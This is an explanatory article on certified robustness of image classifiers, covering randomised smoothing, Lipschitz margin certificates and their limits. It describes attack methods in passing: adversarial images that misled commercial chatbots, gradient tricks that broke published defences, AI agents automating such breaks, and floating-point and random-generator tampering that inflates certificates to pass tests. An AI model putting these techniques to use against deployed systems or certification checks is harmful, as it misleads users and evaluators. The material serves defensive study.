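# Certified robustness from randomised smoothing and Lipschitz bounds, and what it misses when attackers choose their targets

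## What does a robustness certificate promise?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's prediction stays the same for every alteration in a stated set, such as every change to a photograph that shifts no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Certified robustness, the branch of machine-learning security that works with these proofs, grew in the late 2010s after several defences that had done well in tests failed against better attacks. Two of its main methods are randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over a model's answers to many noisy copies of an input, and Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a model's scores can change as its input changes.

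### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Most of this work concerns classifiers, which take an input, such as an image, and return one class from a fixed list. A classifier usually computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. In 2013 two groups, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy, independently showed that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an input could make a trained classifier return a different class. Szegedy's group named the altered input an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that such changes rarely occur by chance. Somebody has to search for the harmful direction, but the search takes little computation.

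Larger models still have this problem. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs with an attack technique about ten years old and computed the changes using only publicly available models. The altered photographs misled commercial systems from several leading companies. In one case, a chatbot recommended a deadly mushroom as safe to eat.

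Proving anything about small changes requires a measure of their size. Write the change as a list of numbers δ, one for each number in the input. Its l2 norm is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Its l-infinity norm is the largest single entry, ignoring signs. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the l2 norm is 0.5 and the l-infinity norm is 0.4. A limit on the l-infinity norm lets an attacker change every pixel a little, while a limit on the l2 norm restricts the overall change, which the attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an l2 norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Zhang's group mostly worked with an l-infinity limit of 8 levels,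 applied to every pixel at once. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 8 levels gives an l2 norm of about 12, so a figure for one norm cannot be read as a figure for the other.

A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose norm is at most a fixed number, called the attacker's budget. The budget is part of the threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, what they can change, and by how much.

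Threat models also differ in when the attacker acts. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates evasion from poisoning. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a model already in use. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes during training, by inserting or changing training data or by tampering with the model itself. NIST finds tampering with the model most common in supply chains and in federated learning, where many clients keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them. The definitions below use evasion because its geometry is easiest to see.

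### Sound, complete, or silent

For a classifier f and an input x, a certificate of radius R is a proof that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with norm at most R. The certified radius is the largest R that a method can prove at x. It has to be sound and may also be complete. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) calls a radius R sound if no input within R of x gets a different class, and complete if it is also true that any larger ball around x contains an input with a different class.

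A certification method must be sound, or it proves nothing. Completeness is desirable but not essential, because the exact question is NP-complete for ordinary neural networks and known exact methods become too slow as networks grow. The survey *SoK* (2020) notes that even approximation is hard in general, since no polynomial-time method can guarantee a radius within a constant fraction of the true one unless P equals NP. Methods for large networks are therefore designed to give a safe underestimate. They either prove that no class-changing perturbation exists within R or fail to prove it, and they may fail even when no such perturbation exists.

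A missing certificate is weak evidence of vulnerability. If the method is incomplete, it does not show that an adversarial example exists, because the method may have run out of precision or time. It is still a reason for caution, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go as far as to argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable and actionable information a certification method now offers.

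*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that returns the class if the check passes and otherwise abstains, giving no class. The surrounding system can then reject the input or hand it to a person. Randomised smoothing estimates its vote from a finite sample, so it also abstains when the leading class has no clear majority. Its guarantee is also probabilistic. In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues accepted at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that was too large.

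Abstention is a security problem as well as an inconvenience, because an attacker who cannot force a wrong answer may still be able to make the classifier abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation slightly smaller than the true robust radius can push the vote close to even and make their prediction procedure abstain often.

### A certificate worked by hand

The exact radius for a two-class linear classifier can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. The classifier computes a score w·x + b and returns one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. If w = (3, 4) and b = −10, the decision boundary, where the score is zero, is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10.

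At the point x = (4, 2), the score is 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, so the classifier returns the positive class. A perturbation δ = (δ₁, δ₂) changes the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. Among all perturbations of l2 norm r, the one that lowers the score most points in the opposite direction to w. It lowers the score by r times the length of w, which is √(9 + 16) = 5. The score therefore stays positive when 10 − 5r > 0, or r < 2.

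In general, the radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, the distance from the point to the boundary. The nearest boundary point to (4, 2) is (2.8, 0.4), exactly 2 away. A step just beyond it changes the class, so the certificate is both sound and complete. Under the l-infinity norm, an attacker can lower both coordinates by r, which reduces the score by 3r + 4r = 7r, so the radius is 10/7, or about 1.43.

A radius that can be computed may still be small. At the point (2, 1.1), the same classifier has a score of 0.4 and a certified l2 radius of 0.08. Brau and colleagues use linear classifiers to distinguish certifiability from robustness, which people tend to confuse. A linear model with small margins is certifiable but not robust, while a network trained on heavily varied data may be hard to fool even if we can't prove it.

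The calculation also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Jin and colleagues built an attack that exploits this rounding. On random linear classifiers, it found class-changing inputs inside the computed radius more than half the time when they measured the size of each perturbation with software that also rounded. When they required the true norm to stay within the radius, the attack still sometimes succeeded, though less often. They propose using interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed lower and upper limits through every step of the computation. The attack does not refute the mathematics of certification, but it shows that an implementation that ignores rounding is less trustworthy than the mathematics.

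### Unchanged does not mean correct

A certificate guarantees that the prediction will not change within a given distance, but not that it is correct. The worked example did not use the true class of the point (4, 2). If that class is negative, the certificate still holds, and the classifier is provably wrong everywhere within a distance of 2. Brau and colleagues see no current approach that comes close to certifying correctness, since that would require access to the true class when the prediction is made.

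Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Every input gets a certificate because no perturbation can change the output, but the model is useless. A certificate also does not show that an input is clean, since an attacker who exceeds the assumed budget can produce an adversarial example that is itself certified.

The usual summary statistic, certified accuracy, measures correctness as well as robustness. At radius r, it is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the method proves a radius of at least r. The constant classifier therefore scores badly. Certified accuracy is computed from test labels, which a deployed system doesn't have, so it describes how a model performs over a collection of inputs and does not show whether the next prediction is right.

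### Proof against testing

Instead of proving robustness, one can attack the model and count the correct predictions that don't change. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 test images right. A certifier proves 55 of those 80 stable at the chosen radius, and the best available attack changes the prediction on 18 of the 80, leaving 62. The true number of correct and robust predictions is therefore between 55 and 62. A stronger attack could lower the upper limit of 62, but the 55 certified predictions hold against every attack within the threat model. Mangal and colleagues accordingly treat accuracy under attack as an upper limit on true robustness, specific to a date and a set of attacks.

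For much of the field's history, that upper limit was far too high. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without proofs from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Standard attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error. These seven defences made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless, so the attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed.

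The attacks were often simple to repair. Some defences cleaned each image with a step that has no usable gradient before passing it to the classifier. Since the cleaned image closely resembles the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as normal but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. With this and two related techniques, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to zero for four of the seven when each was used alone.

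Defenders learned to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more published defences, even though the defenders had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. Part of this work has since been automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found that their strongest group of AI agents broke 37% of real research defences and 87% of simpler, exercise-style ones, using language models that newer generations have since replaced.

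Athalye and colleagues noted the asymmetry behind this record: an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender must show that none exists. A finite list of failed attacks cannot show that. Even adversarial training, which Cohen and colleagues called the most successful empirical defence and which held up in the 2018 study, has this gap, because it trains the model on adversarial examples that an attack has found, and the attack may have missed worse ones. A certificate closes the gap within its threat model because its proof covers every perturbation in the ball, including those that no current attack would find.

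### The order of events

The strength of that claim depends on the order of events. The certifier computes a radius R only after training has fixed the model's weights and an input x has arrived, and it bases R on the model's behaviour at or around that x. Within that radius, an attacker can choose any perturbation with full knowledge of the weights and the certification method. This knowledge does not help, because the proof already covers every choice.

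A guarantee with this structure is ex post, meaning that someone computes it for a given input after the model or training procedure is fixed. Certificates against poisoning can have the same structure, in which case the training procedure and the test input are fixed before anyone computes how much tampering the prediction can withstand. Training a model with certification in mind raises the radii that inputs typically get, but nobody can compute the radius of a new input before seeing it.

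A certificate computed after an attacker has altered x is still useful, provided the attacker kept to the budget. Distance is symmetric, so if the altered input lies within R of the original, the original also lies within R of the altered input, and a certificate computed around the altered input covers both. Mangal and colleagues use this to justify checks at prediction time. Whenever the check passes, the model's answer is the one it would have given to the unaltered input.

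The proof covers every perturbation δ of a fixed input x. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any norm-bounded attack, provided that inputs with different true classes are far enough apart. Their theorem assumes that the attacker chooses the perturbation for each input, but that the inputs are drawn at random. The bound is an average over inputs, so it can be high even when some inputs have almost no protection.

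The two points in the worked example, with certified radii of 2 and 0.08, show the difference. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 who can't choose between them may get the first and fail, but one who can choose will attack the second and succeed, without contradicting either certificate.

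## How does random noise yield a certificate?

We can compute the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary of a linear classifier, but not of a large neural network. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by using the network to build a second classifier, for which we can calculate a safe radius from a count of votes.

Call the network the base classifier, f. Add Gaussian noise ε to an input x, drawing the noise for each pixel value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and record the class that f returns. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f would return most often over all possible draws:

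g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c)

The certificate applies to g, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, including the vote. The designer fixes σ in advance and, in the standard method, uses the same value for every input.

A vote of this kind is stable because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs have similar distributions. Suppose σ = 0.5 and an attacker shifts the input by a perturbation of l2 norm 0.1. The noisy copies of the original and altered inputs then follow two Gaussian distributions whose centres lie 0.1 apart. These overlap so much that the probability of any event, including "f returns class A", differs between them by at most 8 percentage points. If f returns class A on 90% of the noisy copies of the original, it must do so on at least 82% of the noisy copies of the altered input. Class A therefore still wins the vote for any network f and any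 direction of the perturbation.

### From privacy to robustness

The first proof of this kind used differential privacy, which limits how much one record in a database can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. If the model's randomised output is differentially private with respect to the pixels, a small change to the pixels can change the average scores only a little.

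Differential privacy has two parameters, usually written epsilon and delta. Here they are β and γ, to keep them apart from the noise and the perturbation. For every class, the average score s on the original and the average score s′ on the altered input satisfy s ≤ e^β s′ + γ, and the same holds with the two swapped. The leading class's score therefore cannot fall below (s_A − γ)/e^β, and the runner-up's cannot rise above e^β s_B + γ. The prediction is safe if the first number exceeds the second, which rearranges to

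s_A > e^(2β) s_B + (1 + e^β) γ

Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ meets the privacy condition for all perturbations of l2 norm up to σβ/√(2 ln(1.25/γ)), provided β is at most 1. To certify an input, one searches for the β and γ that maximise this norm while still meeting the safety condition. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that the test is exact for any γ, so γ is not a chance that the certificate fails. Uncertainty enters only because they estimate the average scores from a finite sample. Their defence, PixelDP, was the first to give certificates for a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

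Within months, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) derived a tighter bound in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. They replaced the privacy condition with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and calculated how much the distribution of votes must diverge from the original before a different class can lead. The divergence of order α between the noisy versions of the original and perturbed inputs is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²), where δ is the perturbation and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Running a classifier on the noisy inputs cannot increase this divergence, so the leading class cannot change if the divergence is smaller than the amount required.

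When σ = 0.5 and the base classifier returns the leading class on 90% of noisy copies and the runner-up on the other 10%, the privacy argument certifies a radius of about 0.20 and the Rényi argument about 0.52. The formula that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 gives 0.64. The smoothed classifier is the same in all three cases, but the two earlier proofs underestimate its robustness.

### The worst possible base classifier

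Cohen and colleagues derive the certificate from two bounds on the base classifier f. Fix an input x and a perturbation δ, and let X be a noisy copy of x and Y a noisy copy of x + δ. On X, f returns class A with probability at least p_A and each other class with probability at most p_B. Many base classifiers satisfy these bounds. If A is still the most probable class on Y for the least favourable of them, it is also the most probable class on Y for f.

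The least favourable classifier assigns label A to a region that contains a share p_A of X's probability and as little as possible of Y's. This region is built from the points where the ratio of Y's density to X's is lowest, adding points with higher ratios until X's share reaches p_A. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell from one sample which of two distributions it came from.

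For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio at a point z is exp(δ·z/σ² + constant). It depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. The points with a low ratio therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so the worst base classifier is a linear one.

The problem now has one dimension. Measure positions from x along the direction of δ, in units of σ. X becomes a standard normal variable, and Y becomes the same variable shifted by ‖δ‖/σ. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function, which turns a probability back into a position. The region for A is everything below Φ⁻¹(p_A), and its probability under Y is

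Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The worst case for a rival class B puts its region at the far end, where Y gains most. Its probability under Y is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Class A stays ahead as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Since Φ always increases, it is enough to compare what stands inside the brackets, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius:

‖δ‖ < R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

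If p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula simplifies to R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of norm 0.1 can lower A's share of the vote to 86% at worst, and one of norm 0.64 can lower it to 50%.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so the method works for networks of any size and design. Later work derived the same radius by showing that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, which makes smoothing a kind of Lipschitz bound.

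R is also the largest radius that can be proved from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, the worst-case classifier matches both probabilities but its smoothed prediction changes, so a proof of a larger radius would be false. This holds in every direction, so the perturbations that Gaussian smoothing provably withstands form exactly an l2 ball. Other norms call for different noise distributions, and Li and colleagues use Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, to derive a radius for the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

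Although the bound is tight in this sense, a particular network's true radius can be larger than R. For a linear base classifier, the two are equal. In the worked example with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, the true radius at the point (4, 2) was 2. With σ = 1, that classifier returns the positive class on 97.7% of noisy copies, and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional classifier for which the two differ greatly. It returns class B inside a central interval and class A everywhere else, and the interval contains slightly less than half of the noise centred on it. Any move away from the centre gives class B fewer votes, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and no perturbation can change its output. Yet the theorem certifies a radius close to zero at the centre, where the vote is almost even, because the proof uses only the vote share and must hold for every shape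 of class region that could produce it.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by running the network on random noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues give a procedure with four steps:

1. Run f on a small sample of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on a fresh, much larger sample, 100,000 in their experiments, and count how often it returns the candidate.
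3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius σ Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses a fresh sample because the class that leads in the first may lead partly by luck, and reusing that sample would bias the estimate of the class's probability upward. If the first sample leads to the wrong class being chosen, the lower bound from the fresh sample will usually fall below one half and the procedure will abstain.

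The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion. The lower bound is the smallest p_A for which the observed count, or a higher one, has probability at least α. A class with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so when all n copies agree, the lower bound is the p for which pⁿ = α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, p is about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, the radius is 3.81σ.

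This is a ceiling. Even a base classifier that never wavers cannot get more than 3.81σ from 100,000 copies, and a larger sample raises the limit very slowly:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

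The certified radius shrinks sharply when the vote is less lopsided. If about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.90, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64. A unanimous vote at the same σ gives 1.91, about three times as much. Most of the possible radius depends on the last few per cent of the vote.

The failure probability α is the chance that, in one run of the procedure on one input, an unlucky draw of noise leads to a certified radius within which the smoothed classifier isn't actually robust. It does not depend on the attacker's skill. With α = 0.001, up to ten of 10,000 certified inputs would be expected to have overstated radii. For a whole test set, Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns the share of certified inputs into a lower bound on the true share, with its own small chance of error. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the correction made a negligible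 difference.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes much less computation, because it only has to establish which class is most common under the noise. On ImageNet, certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware, while a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. The classifier abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

### Making the base classifier cope with noise

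The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it only gives a useful radius if the classifier recognises noisy images. An ordinary network doesn't, because it was trained on clean photographs. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has an l2 norm of about 194, hundreds of times larger than the perturbations at issue. When Lecuyer and colleagues left the noise out of training, certified accuracy dropped to nearly zero.

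The simplest remedy is to add the same noise to the training images. Cohen and colleagues show that the usual training objective, computed on noisy images, bounds the log-probability that f classifies a noisy copy correctly. They got the best results when training and certification used the same noise level, and training with too little noise did more harm than training with too much. Li and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on a clean image and on a noisy copy.

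A denoiser can do the same job without retraining the classifier from scratch. Lecuyer and colleagues separately trained a small noisy auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and put it in front of an existing ImageNet classifier. They then trained the classifier briefly on the auto-encoder's output, leaving the auto-encoder unchanged. A later version, denoised smoothing, adds the noise first, removes as much as possible with a separate model and classifies the result. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one base classifier. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, work very well as the denoiser.

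With either remedy, the designer still has to choose σ. For a given vote, the certified radius is proportional to σ, but more noise hides more of the image and makes the vote less decisive. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. The noisier classifier was correct and certified at radius 3 on 12% of photographs. At σ = 0.25 that share is zero, because the largest radius that can be certified is 0.95.

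### A different noise level for each input

The best σ varies a lot from image to image, so a single value is a poor compromise. Choosing σ separately for each input breaks the proof if done carelessly, because the theorem compares noisy copies of x with equally noisy copies of x + δ. If the system picks a different σ for x + δ, the theorem no longer applies, and an attacker could look for a perturbation that changes the noise level instead of the vote.

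Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the certificate still holds if σ is constant in a ball around the input, even if it varies outside that ball. The certified radius is then the smaller of the radius within which σ is constant and the radius the ordinary theorem gives for that σ.

Sun and colleagues use two smoothed classifiers. The first, the variance estimator, assigns the image a noise level from a short list. Its classes are the noise levels, so the usual procedure certifies how far this choice is stable. The second classifies the image using the chosen level. If the noise level is stable within 0.8 and the class within 1.1, the certificate covers 0.8. To train the estimator, they certify each training image at every level on the list and use the level with the largest radius as the correct label.

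Either certificate can fail through an unlucky sample, so the two failure probabilities add up. Keeping the total at 0.001 means allowing each certificate 0.0005. With 100,000 copies, this lowers the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ.

Earlier methods varied the noise more awkwardly. Some stored a region around each test input and fixed one σ for that region, so a prediction depended on which inputs had come before. Another chose the largest noise level that could certify the input, which is often not the best one. Compared with such methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, Sun and colleagues report relative gains in certified accuracy of 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. The gains come from matching the noise better to each image, not from a stronger theorem. Their method takes about 60% more computation at prediction time than standard smoothing.

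### More radius from the same votes, or fewer votes

The four-step procedure loses some information when it sets p_B to 1 − p_A. Suppose class A gets 45% of the vote, the runner-up gets 15%, and many other classes share the rest. The shortcut certifies no radius, because 45% is less than half. The full formula gives a radius of about 0.46σ. Such votes are common when σ is large and there are many classes.

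Using the full formula requires bounds on several vote shares that all hold at once. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) shows with a counterexample that earlier work was wrong to split the failure probability in two, because it had to cover every class. The safe rule is to divide it by the number of classes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a total failure probability of 0.001 becomes one in a million for each bound. Bounds that strict are wide, which removes much of the gain from using the full formula.

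Delattre and colleagues address this by merging classes. They use a first sample to see which classes get many votes, then keep the most frequent class and the runner-up separate and put the unlikely classes into one group. No class can have more votes than its group, so an upper bound for the group covers every member. If the group gets more votes than the runner-up, the procedure takes some classes out and treats them separately. When only three categories remain, each bound can use a third of the failure probability instead of a thousandth. They also derive a larger radius for base classifiers known to change slowly, a property the original theorem does not use.

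Other researchers have reduced the number of network runs by stopping early when the vote is clear, using sharper confidence intervals or accepting smaller radii. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, do not run the network on noisy copies at all. They treat most of the network as a linear function near the input, so that Gaussian noise in the image becomes approximately Gaussian noise in the class scores. They then convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one, and draw the votes from that, which takes almost no computation. The method also works without noise in training, and Lin and colleagues report that it reduces the computation for a certificate by nearly a factor of ten, and by up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

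In the standard procedure, the votes come from the smoothed classifier itself, so the only source of error is sampling, which the Clopper–Pearson bound covers. The faster method takes its votes from an approximation of that classifier. The bound still covers sampling error, but it doesn't cover any gap between the approximation and the network's real behaviour under noise. The linear step is accurate for small noise, and smoothing uses large noise. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for the validity of their certificates, but the guarantee depends on the assumptions of that justification, unlike the guarantee of standard smoothing.

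### Where implementations break the proof

The theorem assumes real numbers and perfect Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate. Jin and colleagues exploited rounding to find class-changing inputs just inside a computed radius, but with smoothing, the error can be much larger. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier that takes a single number as input and gets a certified radius of 1.26 at one point, although an input 0.82 away gets the other class.

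The trick relies on rounding. Computers store floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits, so when a computer adds noise to a starting value a and rounds the sum, only certain results are possible, and they depend on a. Subtracting a from a number and adding it back almost always returns the same number if it came from a plus noise, but often doesn't otherwise. Voráček and Hein's base classifier uses this as a test and returns class 1 when the number is unchanged for a = 210/255. All 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255 passed, which produced the large radius. Only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 passed, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0 there.

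This defeats the idea behind the proof, that neighbouring inputs produce overlapping clouds of noisy copies. For two images that differ by at most 2 brightness levels per pixel, each noisy pixel can carry a faint trace of the image it came from. These traces add up over thousands of pixels, leaving a chance of about 2 in 10 million that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other. Voráček and Hein prove that a classifier can get perfect certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes, even though each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a dishonest company could add such a component to pass an official test on known images, much as car makers programmed engines to recognise an emissions test.

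They found no sign that ordinary networks exploit rounding by accident, as the sound and unsound procedures gave almost identical results on the networks they tested. But the repair takes little extra computation, so there is little reason to rely on that finding. Digital images consist of whole-number brightness levels, so the repaired procedure rounds the noisy image to whole levels too. It draws these levels directly from random integers, using probabilities computed to high precision, instead of adding floating-point noise to pixels. When they reused one set of noise for all images, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. Reuse leaves each certificate individually valid, but the failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky set can make many certificates wrong at once. For the single-number example, the repaired procedure certifies 0.6, which is less than 0.82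 and therefore true.

The proof also requires that the base classifier apply the same rule to every noisy copy. Voráček and Hein give the example of a program that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards. A certifier who stops before the millionth call sees a unanimous vote and certifies a prediction that later changes without any attack.

Their repair assumes a fair source of random bits, but an attacker may control that source. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered the default random number generator of NumPy, a widely used Python library. The generator produces 64 bits at a time, one of which sets the sign of the noise value. The strongest version of one attack fixes that bit so that the noise is always positive. The noise then only raises pixel values, so the vote no longer satisfies the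 formula's assumptions.

Among CIFAR-10 images whose predicted class stayed the same, this attack more than doubled the computed radius for 18% and multiplied it by 81 in the worst case. To judge the harm, Dahiya and colleagues cite attacks that Cohen's group ran on its own smoothed ImageNet classifier. Those attacks succeeded on 17% of photographs when the perturbation could reach 1.5 times the certified radius, and on 53% when it could reach twice the radius. An attacker can also use the generator to shrink the radius, which wastes the defender's computing time or forces the classifier to abstain.

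The accuracy of the smoothed classifier barely changed, so a defender who watched only accuracy would not notice the tampering. Dahiya and colleagues report that the standard NIST test suite for random number generators, run with its default settings, did not detect it either. NIST designed that suite for cryptography, and it examines the raw bits, while smoothing depends on the distribution of the Gaussian noise made from them. Dahiya and colleagues therefore also test whether the finished noise follows a normal distribution, and they call on NIST to update its guidance for machine learning. To attack the generator, an attacker must have access to the defender's software, hardware or cloud provider, which is far more access than an ordinary evasion attack requires. A precedent is Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator with a suspected back door that the US National Security Agency promoted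 and a major cryptography library used by default.

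## How does a Lipschitz bound yield a certificate?

Lipschitz methods limit how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes, so a single run without noise is enough to give a certificate. Randomised smoothing instead treats the network as a black box and derives its guarantee from noise added to the input.

A function F has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs are never more than L times as far apart as its inputs:

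‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′

Here F returns the list of class scores. A "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose scores satisfy the inequality, because the predicted class jumps at the decision boundary and so has no Lipschitz constant. The smallest L that satisfies the inequality is the true constant, and any larger L is a valid but looser bound.

### The margin certificate

Suppose the leading class has a score of 2.0 and the runner-up 0.8, a margin of 1.2. The smallest change in the scores that produces a tie lowers the leader by 0.6 and raises the runner-up by 0.6, a distance of √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85. If the Lipschitz constant L is 1, the scores cannot move that far unless the input moves at least as far, so no perturbation with a smaller l2 norm can change the prediction.

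The general proof takes the same steps. Let y be the predicted class and j any rival. The gap F_y − F_j is the inner product of the score list with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap changes by at most √2 times the movement of the scores, which is at most L‖δ‖₂. Hence

F_y(x + δ) − F_j(x + δ) ≥ F_y(x) − F_j(x) − √2 L ‖δ‖₂

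The right-hand side stays positive for every rival as long as

‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 L)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves the certificate in this form, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) extends it to other norms. For example, the factor √2 becomes 2 if L is measured in the l-infinity norm.

The certified radius depends on both the network and the bound we can prove. If we can prove only that L is at most 10 for the network above, the radius drops from 0.85 to 0.085, even though the network and its true robustness have not changed.

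A large margin is not evidence of robustness without a bound on the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the margin and L by ten, so the certified radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which gave it a certified radius of about 0.24.

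### Multiplying the layers

Computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so the usual method bounds each layer separately. If one layer multiplies distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together multiply them by at most L₁L₂. The product of all the layer bounds therefore bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

Each layer's Lipschitz constant is easy to find. A linear layer computes Wx + b. The b cancels when we subtract two outputs, so the layer's constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so its constant is at most 1 plus the constant of those layers combined.

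Most programs find the spectral norm with the power method. They start with a random vector, multiply it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescale it, and repeat. The vector turns towards the direction W stretches most. Brau and colleagues warn that the estimate approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early underestimates L and certifies too large a radius. A newer method, Gram iteration, approaches the true value from above and avoids this error.

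The product of the layers' constants is a valid bound but usually far too large, because multiplying them assumes that every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can. For example, one layer might multiply the first coordinate by 10 and divide the second by 10, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With a margin of 1.2, the product certifies a radius of 0.0085 instead of 0.85. The error also compounds with depth. Overestimating each layer's effect by a factor of two gives a bound about 1,000 times too large after ten layers.

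Tsuzuku and colleagues found that almost all the looseness in the bound for a small, ordinarily trained network came from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. They estimated that this product was about 40 times the true global constant. Using a local constant, which covers only the neighbourhood of one input, would have tightened the bound by a further factor of only 1.13. The remaining gap to the smallest adversarial perturbation they found was a factor of 1.82.

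Sharper bounds exist, but they take more computation. Luo and colleagues describe one that requires solving a large optimisation problem over the whole network. They also describe exact methods for computing local constants, but these work only on small networks. Another method estimates the local constant from a sample of gradients, but the estimate is not a proven bound because the sample may miss the steepest point. Even a perfect estimate would not help if the network is steep, so researchers design networks for which the product is small and close to the true constant.

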